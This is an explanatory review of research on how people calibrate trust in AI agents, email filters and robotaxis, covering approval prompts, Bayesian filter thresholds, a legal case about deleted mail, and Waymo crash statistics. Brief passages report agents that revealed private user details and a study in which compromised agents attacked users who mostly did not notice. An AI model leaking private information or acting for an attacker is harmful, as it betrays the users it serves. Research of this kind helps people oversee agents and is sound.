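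The researchers independently varied how often the agent asked for approval and how much information it had about the participant, which gave nine groups of 50 people. The agent asked for approval before every message, only when a separate model detected sensitive information, or never. It had everything the participant had supplied, only the details they were willing to share, or nothing about them.

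People trusted the agent more when it asked only about risky messages than when it asked about all of them, by 0.49 of a point on the study's trust scale, and they worried less about privacy. An agent that never asked did not differ significantly from one that always did, though the groups may have been too small to detect a modest difference. What the agent knew had a larger effect on trust, which was 0.88 of a point higher when the agent had only the details people were willing to share than when it had all their details. Having details that people didn't want to share also reduced their trust in the agent less when it asked at risky moments.

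Zhang and colleagues think this is because people felt more in control. Participants whose agent asked only about risks reported more control than those who approved every message, although they had less. The researchers suggest that constant requests tire people and shift the burden of spotting problems onto them. But participants reported their sense of control and their trust in the same survey, so the study can't confirm that one led to the other.

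The agent with full access sometimes revealed things its user had marked as private. When it asked only about risky messages, 68% of users recognised this, compared with 62% when it always asked and 58% when it never asked. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that selective requests help people supervise the agent. But each group had 50 people, so these percentages represent 34, 31 and 29 users, and the difference of three between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

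The result fits what the students wanted from OpenClaw, since their wish for approval rose sharply for the email and stayed low for everything else. It also suggests that the tenant would be happiest with an agent that rebooks her flight without asking but stops for her approval before it answers the landlord. To do that, the agent has to recognise which actions need her approval. The detector in this experiment raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 disclosures, about one in six. People who should have been warned but weren't generally trusted the agent less. A sentence that commits someone to another year's rent may be harder to detect than a private detail.

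### Whether trust follows reliability

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people trust an agent more on the tasks it does well, as they should. The 248 participants each had an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch. Three of the six plans contained a flaw. The table shows how many of the 63 people who could only watch trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome, and how often each plan did so.

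| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Result was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94% while success ranged from 0% to 98%. In Lee and See's terms, people's trust had poor resolution. On average, people trusted the flawed plans (86%) almost as often as the correct ones (87%).

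Some of this trust was reasonable. He and colleagues count trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, but the agent usually paid off the credit card despite the flaw in that plan, so participants had good reason to trust it. The plan for Japan was perfect, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have foreseen from the plan. The currency plan failed because it put two transactions into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial minutes earlier and understandably forgot it.

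People's trust in the finished work is harder to justify. Of the people who could only watch the agent, 52% trusted the outcome of the currency exchanges, even though the agent never completed both for any of them. For the trip to Japan, at least 57% trusted a wrong result.

People who could edit plans had no better calibrated trust than people who couldn't, although 104 of the 121 changed at least one plan. Their edits tended to improve the currency plan but damage some of the good ones, so average quality fell slightly. Approving each action raised the success rate for the trip to Japan from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan, but it did not significantly improve the match between people's trust and the results. An approval step may therefore be more useful for catching mistakes than for teaching people how far to trust an agent.

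The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models of 2026, so its failure rate doesn't show how often current agents fail. Plausible plans may well still be a problem, because newer models also write more convincingly.

Mistakes can be even harder to notice when an attacker causes them deliberately. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people who each completed three realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or managing an inbox, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. The rate of noticing was 8.6% when people had seen only a general risk notice at the start, 20% when a reminder accompanied every reply, and 25% when an alert interrupted their work. Only 2.7% correctly identified what was wrong.

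The exact rates are uncertain. Li and colleagues also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, so the lower percentages probably describe tasks rather than people. They report the sizes of the three groups both as about 100 each and as 183, 60 and 60, which makes it harder to judge how much the alerts helped. Because every task contained an attack, the study can't show how often people would have suspected an honest agent. But on any reading of the figures, most people missed most of the attacks.

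People who missed an attack often said they trusted AI agents more after the session than before. Some took the security warnings as a sign that the system was well made. This is a problem for the idea that people learn to trust an agent from its record, because they cannot take into account failures they did not notice. Users can miss ordinary faults too. In Shome and colleagues' study, 14 of the 31 participants ran into an operational error, and many of those using Operator did not realise anything had gone wrong.

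### How people learn from a record they can see

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment that removed this difficulty by showing people the right answer every time. The 240 participants did ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. In each round they either answered themselves or let an AI answer. They then saw whether the AI had been right and estimated its chance of being right next time. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

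They compared these estimates with those of an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose the learner expects the AI to be right with probability *m*, and is as confident in this as if she had seen *n* rounds. After the next round, her estimate should move by (*f* − *m*) / (*n* + 1), where *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. If she expects 60% and *n* is 9, a right answer should raise her estimate by 4 percentage points and a wrong one should lower it by 6.

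People moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this example would mean 2 points up or 3 points down. The researchers had calculated each person's *n* by asking in advance how one right or wrong answer would change their mind, so participants also reacted less than their own predictions implied. If users of real agents learn this slowly, they will take too long to trust a good agent or to stop trusting a bad one.

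Older research suggests that failures affect trust much more than successes do. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a few mistakes avoid it even when it is better than the alternative. Biswas and colleagues summarise this as trust falling further than Bayes' rule would justify. Their own result suggests the opposite, but it averages over successes and failures, so people might still have reacted more strongly to failures.

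Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Research on "algorithm appreciation" shows that people can also rely on algorithms too readily, and He and colleagues see the same tendency in their participants, who trusted flawed plans. They suggest that people may trust a convincing system too much until they notice a mistake and then turn sharply against it, in which case the same person could show first appreciation and then aversion.

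Biswas and colleagues also measured how trust carries over from one task to another. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they began the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. General optimism about AI would raise both ratings, so it may explain some of this link. But it can't explain why the AI's real accuracy on one task also predicted what people expected on the next, since the order of the tasks was random.

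The researchers treat any carry-over of trust as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict when the same system does both, since a user who knows nothing else about it can reasonably take good performance on one task as weak evidence about another. The mistake is inferring too much. People who had just seen the AI get 90% of the picture questions right had little reason to expect it to do well on grammar, where it was right 30% of the time.

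A tenant whose agent has booked thirty flights without trouble may therefore expect it to handle her lease well too. But several students thought OpenClaw was competent and still wanted to approve the email, which suggests a limit. Pochampally and colleagues propose that beliefs about competence carry over between tasks while the wish for control does not. No experiment described here tests this directly, and the AI in Biswas and colleagues' study gave answers but took no actions.

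### Delegating or doing it yourself

Most of these participants had to use the agent, but Biswas and colleagues let people choose whether to delegate to an AI. People delegated more often when they thought the AI was accurate and less often when they felt confident in themselves. When the researchers considered both factors together, rating the AI 10 points more accurate raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and feeling 10 points more confident lowered them by about 14%.

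*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to ordinary software. It asked 73 undergraduates to complete 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts. A third had only the usual buttons and forms. Another third also had an AI assistant that could carry out the tasks, and the last third had the same assistant and were told to rely on it as much as possible.

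Participants did not use the assistant less for riskier operations, although the researchers had expected them to. They exchanged an average of 0.39 messages with it on tasks that involved deleting something, the same as on tasks that involved only reading. The average was 0.35 for creating records and 0.25 for updating them, and the differences were not statistically significant.

This seems to contradict the OpenClaw study, where the kind of task mattered a great deal. But the students in that study rated how much they wanted to approve an action, while the researchers here counted messages, which is a poor measure of trust. A careful person might delegate a deletion and then check it closely, and a failed request produces more messages than a successful one. The records also belonged to a website built for the experiment, so participants had little to lose from a mistaken deletion. Dizon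 and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive.

Their clearer finding is that use of the assistant varied far more between people than between tasks. About half of the variation came from stable differences between individuals. Some participants hardly used the assistant even when told to rely on it. The researchers suspect that some people are generally more inclined to trust machines, but they didn't measure trust. Biswas and colleagues did measure it. They found that, before people had seen the AI do anything, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with an 8-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy.

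These differences make it more plausible that part of the rise in auto-approve came from cautious users leaving. People told to rely on the assistant averaged 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 10 for people without it, but the groups took about the same amount of time.

### Trust over months

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study spent 12 to 15 minutes on it, and the OpenClaw sessions lasted about 45 minutes. People can form an impression of an agent in that time, but they are unlikely to see a rare failure. If an agent fails at one task in 200, only about 5% of people would see it fail in ten tries. Researchers therefore have to study agents that fail often, and even the most accurate AI in Biswas and colleagues' experiment was wrong one time in ten. These experiments can't show how someone would react to an agent's first serious mistake after a year without one. Lee and See would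 expect trust based only on past performance to be fragile at that point.

People also learn about real failures late, if at all. A participant who sees the right answer after every round can adjust her trust at once, but a tenant might not discover that her agent had renewed her lease until she tries to move out. Real users can also stop using an agent at any time, so an experiment that keeps everyone to the end can't measure how many people would have left.

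Attention may also change over months. Anthropic's testers became worse at blocking dangerous commands within a single session, and Li and colleagues call for studies that follow people at work for weeks or months to see whether their vigilance declines. Pochampally and colleagues ask whether delegation regret fades with experience. If it does, people may have learned that the agent writes good emails, or they may have stopped reading what it sends. To find out which, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and occasionally plant a mistake to see whether they catch it.

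## How people came to let software filter their email

People have let software sort their email for more than twenty years, far longer than any of these experiments lasted, so email filtering is a good place to look for evidence that a record of success makes people trust software. Early designers of email agents expected trust to grow that way, but the filters most people ended up with spread differently.

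### An assistant that suggests before it acts

In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes and colleagues at MIT built email agents that learned by watching their users. According to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on a 1994 article by Maes, such an agent faces two problems. One is competence, which means knowing when and how to help. The other is trust, which Maes understood as the user feeling comfortable delegating.

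Whenever the user filed, deleted or answered a message, the email agent described in *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) stored what she did, along with details such as the sender and the words in the subject line. When a new message came in, the agent looked up the most similar past messages and predicted that she would do the same again. It gave each prediction a confidence score, which was higher when the past messages closely resembled the new one and she had handled them the same way.

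The agent then compared this score with two thresholds. If the score passed the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action to the user. If it also passed the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted without asking and listed the action in a report she could inspect. The user set both thresholds separately for each type of action, so she could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. The tenant might let such an agent file newsletters at scores above 0.6, but delete messages only at scores above 0.95.

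In *Experience with Rule Induction and k-Nearest Neighbor Methods for Interface Agents*, Payne, Edwards and Green (1997) used a similar scheme in their mail agent, Magi. They reasoned that a user can tolerate a message in the wrong mailbox, but that deleting mail or forwarding it to someone else is more serious. This caution was necessary because even the better of Magi's two learning methods chose the right mailbox only 65% of the time on average.

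Maes and Kozierok thought it was probably a mistake to give people a highly capable and independent agent from the start, because they would feel that they had lost control and didn't understand what was going on. An agent that begins with few abilities and slowly gains more gives its user time to learn how it makes decisions. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," Maes said in a 1995 interview included in Elon University's database of predictions. The agent can also explain its decisions by pointing to earlier messages that the user handled the same way. In Lee and See's terms, she learns about the agent's process as well as its performance, so her trust is based on both.

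The early tests of this theory about users did not involve any users. Maes and Kozierok ran seven calendar agents through several months' worth of simulated meeting requests. The agents came to make mostly correct predictions, and they assigned low confidence to almost all of the wrong ones. A do-it threshold needs those results to work, but they can't show that people's trust grows as the agent improves. Decades later, Rogers reported in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* that Maes was still optimistic about agents but worried that people trust AI tools when they shouldn't. Maes also thought that engineers were neglecting how people interact with them.

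### How a spam filter weighs the evidence

A spam filter has a narrower job than Maes's agents because it only decides whether a message is spam. Many early filters used hand-written rules, such as blocking any message that contained "be over 21". In 1998, researchers began publishing filters that learned from examples using Bayes' rule, the formula behind Biswas and colleagues' ideal learner.

A Bayesian filter starts with mail that people have sorted into spam and wanted mail. For each word, it calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the word is in spam than in wanted mail. To judge a new message, the filter multiplies the odds that any incoming message is spam by the likelihood ratio of each word it finds.

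Suppose half of the tenant's incoming mail is spam, so the odds start at 1 to 1. A new message contains one word that is 20 times as common in spam as in wanted mail, and another that is 10 times as common. The filter calculates

1 × 20 × 10 = 200.

The odds that the message is spam are now 200 to 1. That is a probability of 200/201, or about 99.5%.

Words typical of wanted mail lower the odds that a message is spam. If the message also contains her landlord's surname, which is 50 times as common in her wanted mail as in her spam, the odds drop to 4 to 1, or 80%. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one incoming message in six were spam, the odds would start at 1 to 5, and the two suspicious words would raise them to 40 to 1, or about 97.6%.

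Real likelihood ratios can be larger than these. In *A Plan for Spam*, an essay about a home-made filter, the programmer Graham (2002) reports that the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives. If that means 1.2% of the wanted messages contained the word, its likelihood ratio was about 66.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the words occur independently of each other within spam and within wanted mail, and they often don't. If the tenant's two suspicious words nearly always appear together, the second adds almost no information, and the odds should stay close to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Filters that ignore this are called "naive" Bayesian filters. They can still rank messages well by how likely they are to be spam, but the probabilities they calculate tend to be too close to 0 or 100%.

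### When the filter should act

A message that is 99.5% likely to be spam has one chance in 200 of being wanted. Whether the filter should act on it depends on how bad it would be to treat a wanted message as spam.

Let *p* be the probability that a message is spam, and count the cost of letting one spam message through as 1. A false positive costs λ (the Greek letter lambda) times as much. If the filter blocks the message, there is a 1 − *p* chance that it was wanted, so the expected cost is λ(1 − *p*). If the filter lets the message through, the expected cost is *p*. Blocking is better when

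λ(1 − *p*) < *p*,

which rearranges to

*p* > λ/(1 + λ).

In terms of odds, the rule is even simpler, because the filter should act when the odds of spam are greater than λ.

*Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, 2000) gives λ a different value for each of three ways a filter might handle suspected spam. The table applies those values to the tenant's message.

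| What the filter does | λ | It acts above | The 99.5% message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the message but leaves it in the inbox | 1 | 50% | Marked |
| Returns it and asks the sender to use another address | 9 | 90% | Returned |
| Deletes it | 999 | 99.9% | Stays in the inbox |

The filter gives the message the same probability of being spam in every row. It may mark or return the message but not delete it, because the sender can resend a returned message, while a deleted one is lost. Maes's users would have been applying similar reasoning if they set a higher do-it threshold for actions that were harder to reverse. The researchers chose values of λ that seemed reasonable to them and didn't measure how much harm losing a message does.

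Androutsopoulos and colleagues also used λ to work out whether a filter was worth having. They tested several on 481 spam messages and 2,412 wanted ones from a mailing list for linguists. One was the set of keyword rules that came with Microsoft's Outlook 2000. In the version that did best when λ was 9, the rules caught about 189 spam messages but also blocked about 25 wanted ones. If each missed spam message counts as 1 and each blocked wanted message as 9, these mistakes add up to 292 plus 225, or 517. With no filter the total would have been 481, so a user who weighed mistakes this way would have been better off without one.

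The standard is much harder to meet when the filter deletes mail. Deleting one legitimate message then counts as much as letting through 999 spam messages, more than twice the 481 in the test. The Bayesian filter did better than no filter only when the researchers gave it exactly 300 words to look for, and nobody setting up a real filter could expect to pick the right number. In a companion paper, *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues concluded that the filter was "not viable when blocked messages are deleted" but was useful with additional safety nets. Whether a filter of a given accuracy is worth using can therefore depend on whether people can recover from its mistakes.

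### Protecting wanted mail

In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues had already argued that losing a wanted message is usually far worse than receiving an unwanted one. Their filter therefore classed a message as junk only if its probability of being junk was above 99.9%, which is the threshold for a λ of 999.

Sahami and colleagues then tried the filter on all the mail one person received in a week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and wrongly classed 3 of the 177 wanted messages as junk. One was spam that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news stories that the user didn't consider very important. They concluded that the user would have lost nothing significant and that such a filter was ready for practical use.

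That conclusion was generous for a test with one user and one week of mail. At the same rate, the user would lose about 150 wanted messages a year, and some of them would probably matter. The filter's probabilities implied that at most about one in 1,000 of the messages it classed as junk would be wanted, but 3 out of 39 were. The λ/(1 + λ) rule relies on accurate probabilities to protect wanted mail. Sahami and colleagues acknowledge that a naive Bayesian filter doesn't give very accurate ones, though they considered the threshold reasonable anyway.

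Graham protected wanted mail differently, by counting every appearance of a word in a wanted message twice. This roughly halves each likelihood ratio. In the tenant's example, 20 and 10 become 10 and 5, and the odds of spam fall from 200:1 to 50:1, a probability of 98%. The filter treated anything above 90% as spam, which matches a λ of 9. This is close to Graham's view that most users find a missing message about ten times as bad as a spam message. He thought the exact threshold made little difference because few messages had probabilities in the middle of the range.

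Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and produced no false positives. It had learned from its tester's own mail, so it may not have done as well for others, and seeing no false positives in a test doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Graham also pointed out that users are more likely to ignore everything a very good filter catches, so they are less likely to rescue a wanted message that ends up among the spam. Each false positive therefore does more harm as filters get more accurate, even though there are fewer of them.

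### Why people accepted filters

By the time Graham's essay came out, spam was a serious threat to email. In *Spam*, a report on a Pew Internet & American Life Project survey, Fallows (2003) estimated that almost half of all email was junk. A member of the US Federal Trade Commission warned that spam was about to kill email. Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007) shows how email users' survey answers changed over the next few years.

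| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam has made email or being online unpleasant or annoying | 71% | 77% | 67% | 63% |
| Spam has made them use email less | 25% | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| Spam has made them trust email less | 52% | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| They use filters from their email provider or employer | – | – | 65% | 71% |

People were less bothered by spam in 2007 than in 2003, and more of them were using filters, but they didn't trust email any more than before. The surveys contain little evidence about whether people trusted the filters themselves. The closest evidence is from 2003, when 30% of email users were concerned that their filters might block incoming mail and 23% were concerned that other people's filters might block what they sent. The 2007 report gives no figure for either concern, so we can't tell from it whether a good record reduced them.

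The filters' record probably did help. Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam*, on the 2005 survey, compares users' answers with an estimate from the security company MessageLabs that spam volume had risen by 83%. Users reported only a modest increase, so most of the additional spam wasn't reaching their inboxes. Pew suggested that filters had improved or become more widely used, or that people had become better at avoiding spam. The comparison is evidence that filters were catching spam, which is the part of their record that users can easily see, but it doesn't show how much wanted mail the filters were losing.

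People may also have become less bothered by spam for reasons unrelated to trust in software. The share of people who had received pornographic spam, the kind that upset people most, fell from 71% in 2004 to 52% in 2007, although filters may have caused part of that drop. Some people may also have got used to spam. Gray (2005), in *Americans Learning to Live With Spam Agita*, compared their attitude to how people come to terms with death and taxes.

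Going without a filter was also very unpleasant. Fallows reports that the internet provider AOL was blocking about 67 spam messages per inbox per day, or up to 80% of its incoming mail. Otherwise, customers would have had to find and delete these by hand. People also make mistakes when they sort mail themselves, and 55% of those with personal accounts already said it was sometimes hard to get to the messages they wanted to read. A customer could therefore sensibly have preferred the filter to sorting everything herself, even if she had serious doubts about it.

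Many people never had to make that choice. AOL and Microsoft's MSN reported blocking 2.4 billion spam messages a day before they reached customers' inboxes. In the same survey, 62% of people with work email said their employer filtered it, while 37% of those with a personal account had applied filters of their own. By 2007, 71% of email users were using filters from a provider or employer, compared with 41% who had applied their own. Some of the 71% may have switched the filter on themselves, since Pew Research Center asked what people had done to keep spam out.

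Maes had imagined that users would watch the agent make suggestions, see its reasons and give it more authority one type of action at a time. But customers whose provider blocked spam before it arrived saw no suggestions and set no thresholds. They relied on the filter from the day they opened their accounts, and came to trust it only later, if at all.

The junk folder is another reason people could accept filters without trusting them much. If a filter moves suspected spam into a folder instead of deleting it, the user can find a message that was moved by mistake and put it back. This lowers λ, and with it the level of certainty the filter needs. It also lowers the user's perceived risk.

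But the spam folder only helps if people check it. In a 2007 Pew survey, 51% of email users said they checked theirs at least once in a while for messages put there by mistake, and 46% said they did so almost never or not at all. If someone never looks and their provider eventually empties the folder, moving a message there is much the same as deleting it.

Suppose moving a wanted message to the spam folder does 9 times as much harm as leaving spam in the inbox if the tenant finds the message in time, and 999 times as much if she doesn't. If she finds half of these messages, the average is 504 times as much harm. The filter should then move a message only when the odds of spam are above 504 to 1, so it should leave the 99.5% message, with odds of 199 to 1, in her inbox. It should move that message only if she would find at least about 81% of misplaced messages in time. A provider that sets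 one threshold for everybody will therefore move messages too readily for users who never check the folder, unless it sets the threshold very high for everyone.

People would probably have abandoned filters that kept losing obviously important mail, so accuracy must be part of the explanation. But the surveys don't show that users came to trust filters by watching them succeed. It is at least as plausible that use rose because filters spared people a miserable chore, usually let them undo filtering mistakes, and were often already turned on. Spam filters are therefore good evidence that people will come to rely on software that acts for them, but much weaker evidence that they do so because of its track record.

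### Mistakes that users never see

A spam filter makes two kinds of mistake, and one is easier for users to notice. If the filter misses a spam message, the user sees it in the inbox. But when the filter blocks a wanted message, it makes a silent error, meaning that the person affected gets no sign that anything has gone wrong.

Suppose a filter blocks one wanted message in 500, and the tenant is sent 20 wanted messages a day. It will block about 15 a year. If she never opens her junk folder, she will learn of a mistake only when someone asks why she hasn't replied, and most people don't follow up on an unanswered email. After a year she may have heard about one or two of the 15, so she may reasonably think the filter almost never makes mistakes.

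She would then trust the filter partly because she never saw its failures. Similarly, the participants in Li and colleagues' experiment missed an attack and came away trusting agents more. Unnoticed errors also make it harder for providers to measure how well their filters work. A provider can learn of a false positive when a user moves the message back to the inbox, but nearly half of Pew's respondents hardly ever looked for such messages. A count of these corrections will therefore understate false positives, and it could fall because users become less careful, even if the filter hasn't improved. AOL and MSN reported blocking 2.4 billion messages a day, but that figure doesn't show how many of them somebody wanted.

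A silent error can be very expensive, and one may have been for the law firm in the Florida District Courts of Appeal's *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017). In March 2014, a trial court ordered the utilities authority to pay the other side's legal fees in a dispute over the compulsory purchase of property. LMICK's *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity to Appeal* puts the fees at as much as $1,000,000. The court's clerk emailed the order to both sides two days later. The authority's law firm, Odom & Barlow, said it didn't see the order until the time to appeal had run out, and asked the court to reissue it so that the authority could appeal.

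Since 2011, the spam filter built into the firm's email server had been set to delete suspected spam permanently, without putting it in a folder or telling anyone. The firm's computer consultant had warned that the filter was very unreliable and might delete genuine mail, and had recommended paying an outside company to do the filtering. The firm declined because of the cost. It was therefore using a poor filter for permanent deletion, the one job that Androutsopoulos and colleagues say requires near certainty.

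The court refused to help because it found that the firm had made "a conscious decision to use a defective email system" to save money, which was not the kind of neglect the law excuses. It also faulted the lawyers for relying on email alone. A paralegal at the opposing firm checked the court's website every three weeks for new orders, and Odom & Barlow would have learned of the order in time if it had done the same. ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails* reports that lawyers were treating the decision as a cautionary tale.

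A junk folder might not have saved the appeal. The Florida judges cited a federal case in which a court notice had gone to a lawyer's spam folder and the appeal court had also declined to excuse the lawyer. The message was recoverable, but nobody retrieved it in time. A junk folder lets users recover a wrongly filtered message, but it can't reverse what happens while the message goes unread.

The clerk's records showed that the firm's server had accepted the email containing the order, and the consultant thought the filter might then have deleted it. Nobody could check, because the firm had turned off the server's logs to save disk space and kept no backups. The firm found out about the order only because the fees went unpaid and the other side got in touch. By then the filter had been deleting suspected spam for about three years, and there was no record of what it had deleted.

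## How far the robotaxi safety record has produced trust

Robotaxis leave a much better record of their failures than Odom & Barlow's spam filter did. Companies that run robotaxis in the United States must report crashes to the federal government, and Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Researchers can therefore calculate a crash rate and compare it with human drivers' rate. If a good safety record produces trust, robotaxis should be one of the easiest cases in which to see this.

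### From safety drivers to freeways

Engineers class Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means that the automation does all the driving, without supervision, within its operating domain. Waymo began with a small domain and enlarged it in steps. When California first let the company test cars with no driver, they could use only parts of Mountain View, Palo Alto and three neighbouring towns, according to Automotive Fleet. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco two years later and Los Angeles the year after that, then started on a small scale in Austin during 2024. These dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

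In California, a company has to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its cars. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that rules approved by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for ordinary cars. Charging fares requires separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which can take much longer. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV added San Diego, Sacramento and other areas to the company's operating domain on 21 November 2025. The CPUC approved the passenger safety plan for the enlarged domain nearly nine months later (CPUC, 2026).

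Waymo had driven on freeways for years before it offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Police1 reported that a passenger could then travel 45 miles from near San Francisco's City Hall to San Jose's airport. A year later Waymo was operating in 15 American cities and providing more than half a million rides a week.

The company and its regulators decided when the cars could run without a safety driver. Passengers, unlike the users Maes had in mind, had little part in these decisions and were offered the finished service. Growth in rides therefore can't show that passengers' trust led to each expansion.

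### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS summary, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with about 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind reported to police.

Comparing the raw reports would have given the opposite result, with Waymo appearing to crash 83% more often than human drivers. Over those 50 million miles, Waymo reported 372 crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. But federal rules at the time required robotaxi companies to report any physical contact, however slight. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and they fail to report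 over half of all crashes.

To make the two sets of reports comparable, Teoh and colleagues sorted the robotaxi crashes as follows:

1. They merged duplicate reports of the same crash, which reduced 1,692 records from all companies to 977 incidents.
2. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, while a person was driving, or without a real crash, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also dropped two with too little information. This left 736.
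3. They read the company's description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 and counted all of these.
4. They kept the 64 that involved a Waymo with no driver, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

The crash figures for human drivers come from police data for the same places and years. They exclude freeway crashes because driverless Waymos didn't use freeways in that period. The table shows the results for each city.

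| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

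The Austin result is very weak evidence, because one fewer crash would have changed it from 4% more crashes than human drivers to 48% fewer. The mix of cities doesn't explain the overall result. At each city's human crash rate, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes over the miles Waymo drove there, and Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The result depends much more on the researchers' judgement in step 3, where they dismissed 308 of Waymo's 372 crashes as too minor to report. Human drivers would have about 203 crashes over 50 million miles at their overall rate, so Waymo's advantage would disappear only if about 139 of those 308, or 45%, should have been counted. Teoh and colleagues checked the dismissed crashes from all companies and found signs of police involvement in 16%. If the same share of Waymo's 308 should have counted, Waymo would still have had about 44% fewer crashes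 than human drivers. The estimate of 68% fewer crashes is therefore uncertain, and chance alone could put it anywhere from 60% to 75%, but it is hard to attribute the whole difference to chance or misjudged crashes.

The San Francisco and Phoenix comparisons may be off in opposite directions. Waymo's San Francisco service covered roughly the city itself, while the human figure also includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. If people crash more often per mile on crowded city streets, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. The Phoenix comparison may overstate it, because Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was only $300, which adds minor crashes to the human total.

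Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer crashes in which anyone was hurt, partly because 31 of the 64 cars were empty and had no passengers to injure. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can do better than that average without being "safe". A sober, careful driver would be harder to beat.

Waymo's own figures are similar and cover more driving. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, reports Waymo's claim that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a driver up to June 2026. Waymo says they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The IIHS figure for injuries supports the 82% figure, but it covers far fewer and earlier miles, and the researchers also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

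### Whether public opinion followed

Trust has hardly changed nationally. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) describes an index of how comfortable American vehicle owners are with fully self-driving vehicles. On a 100-point scale, the index was 37 in 2023, 39 in 2024 and 39 again in April 2026. Over roughly the same period, Waymo's total driverless mileage grew about 27-fold, from about 10 million miles by the end of 2023 to more than 270 million by June 2026.

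The index also covers self-driving trucks and buses, and whether people would buy a self-driving vehicle, so it measures more than trust in robotaxis. The survey leaves out people who don't own a vehicle, who may have the most use for a robotaxi. But answers to a more direct question were similar. Fewer than one in four of the people JD Power asked were comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. In Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025), 56% of adults said they were unlikely to try a service such as Waymo if it were available to them.

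People's answers also depend on what the vehicle would be carrying. JD Power found that 54% had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% to transport children. The same car could run both errands with the same chance of crashing, but a crash would be worse with children aboard. Patrick called this severity perceived risk, and because of it even a perfectly informed parent might answer the two questions differently. A better safety record lowers the chance of a crash without reducing how much a parent could lose in one.

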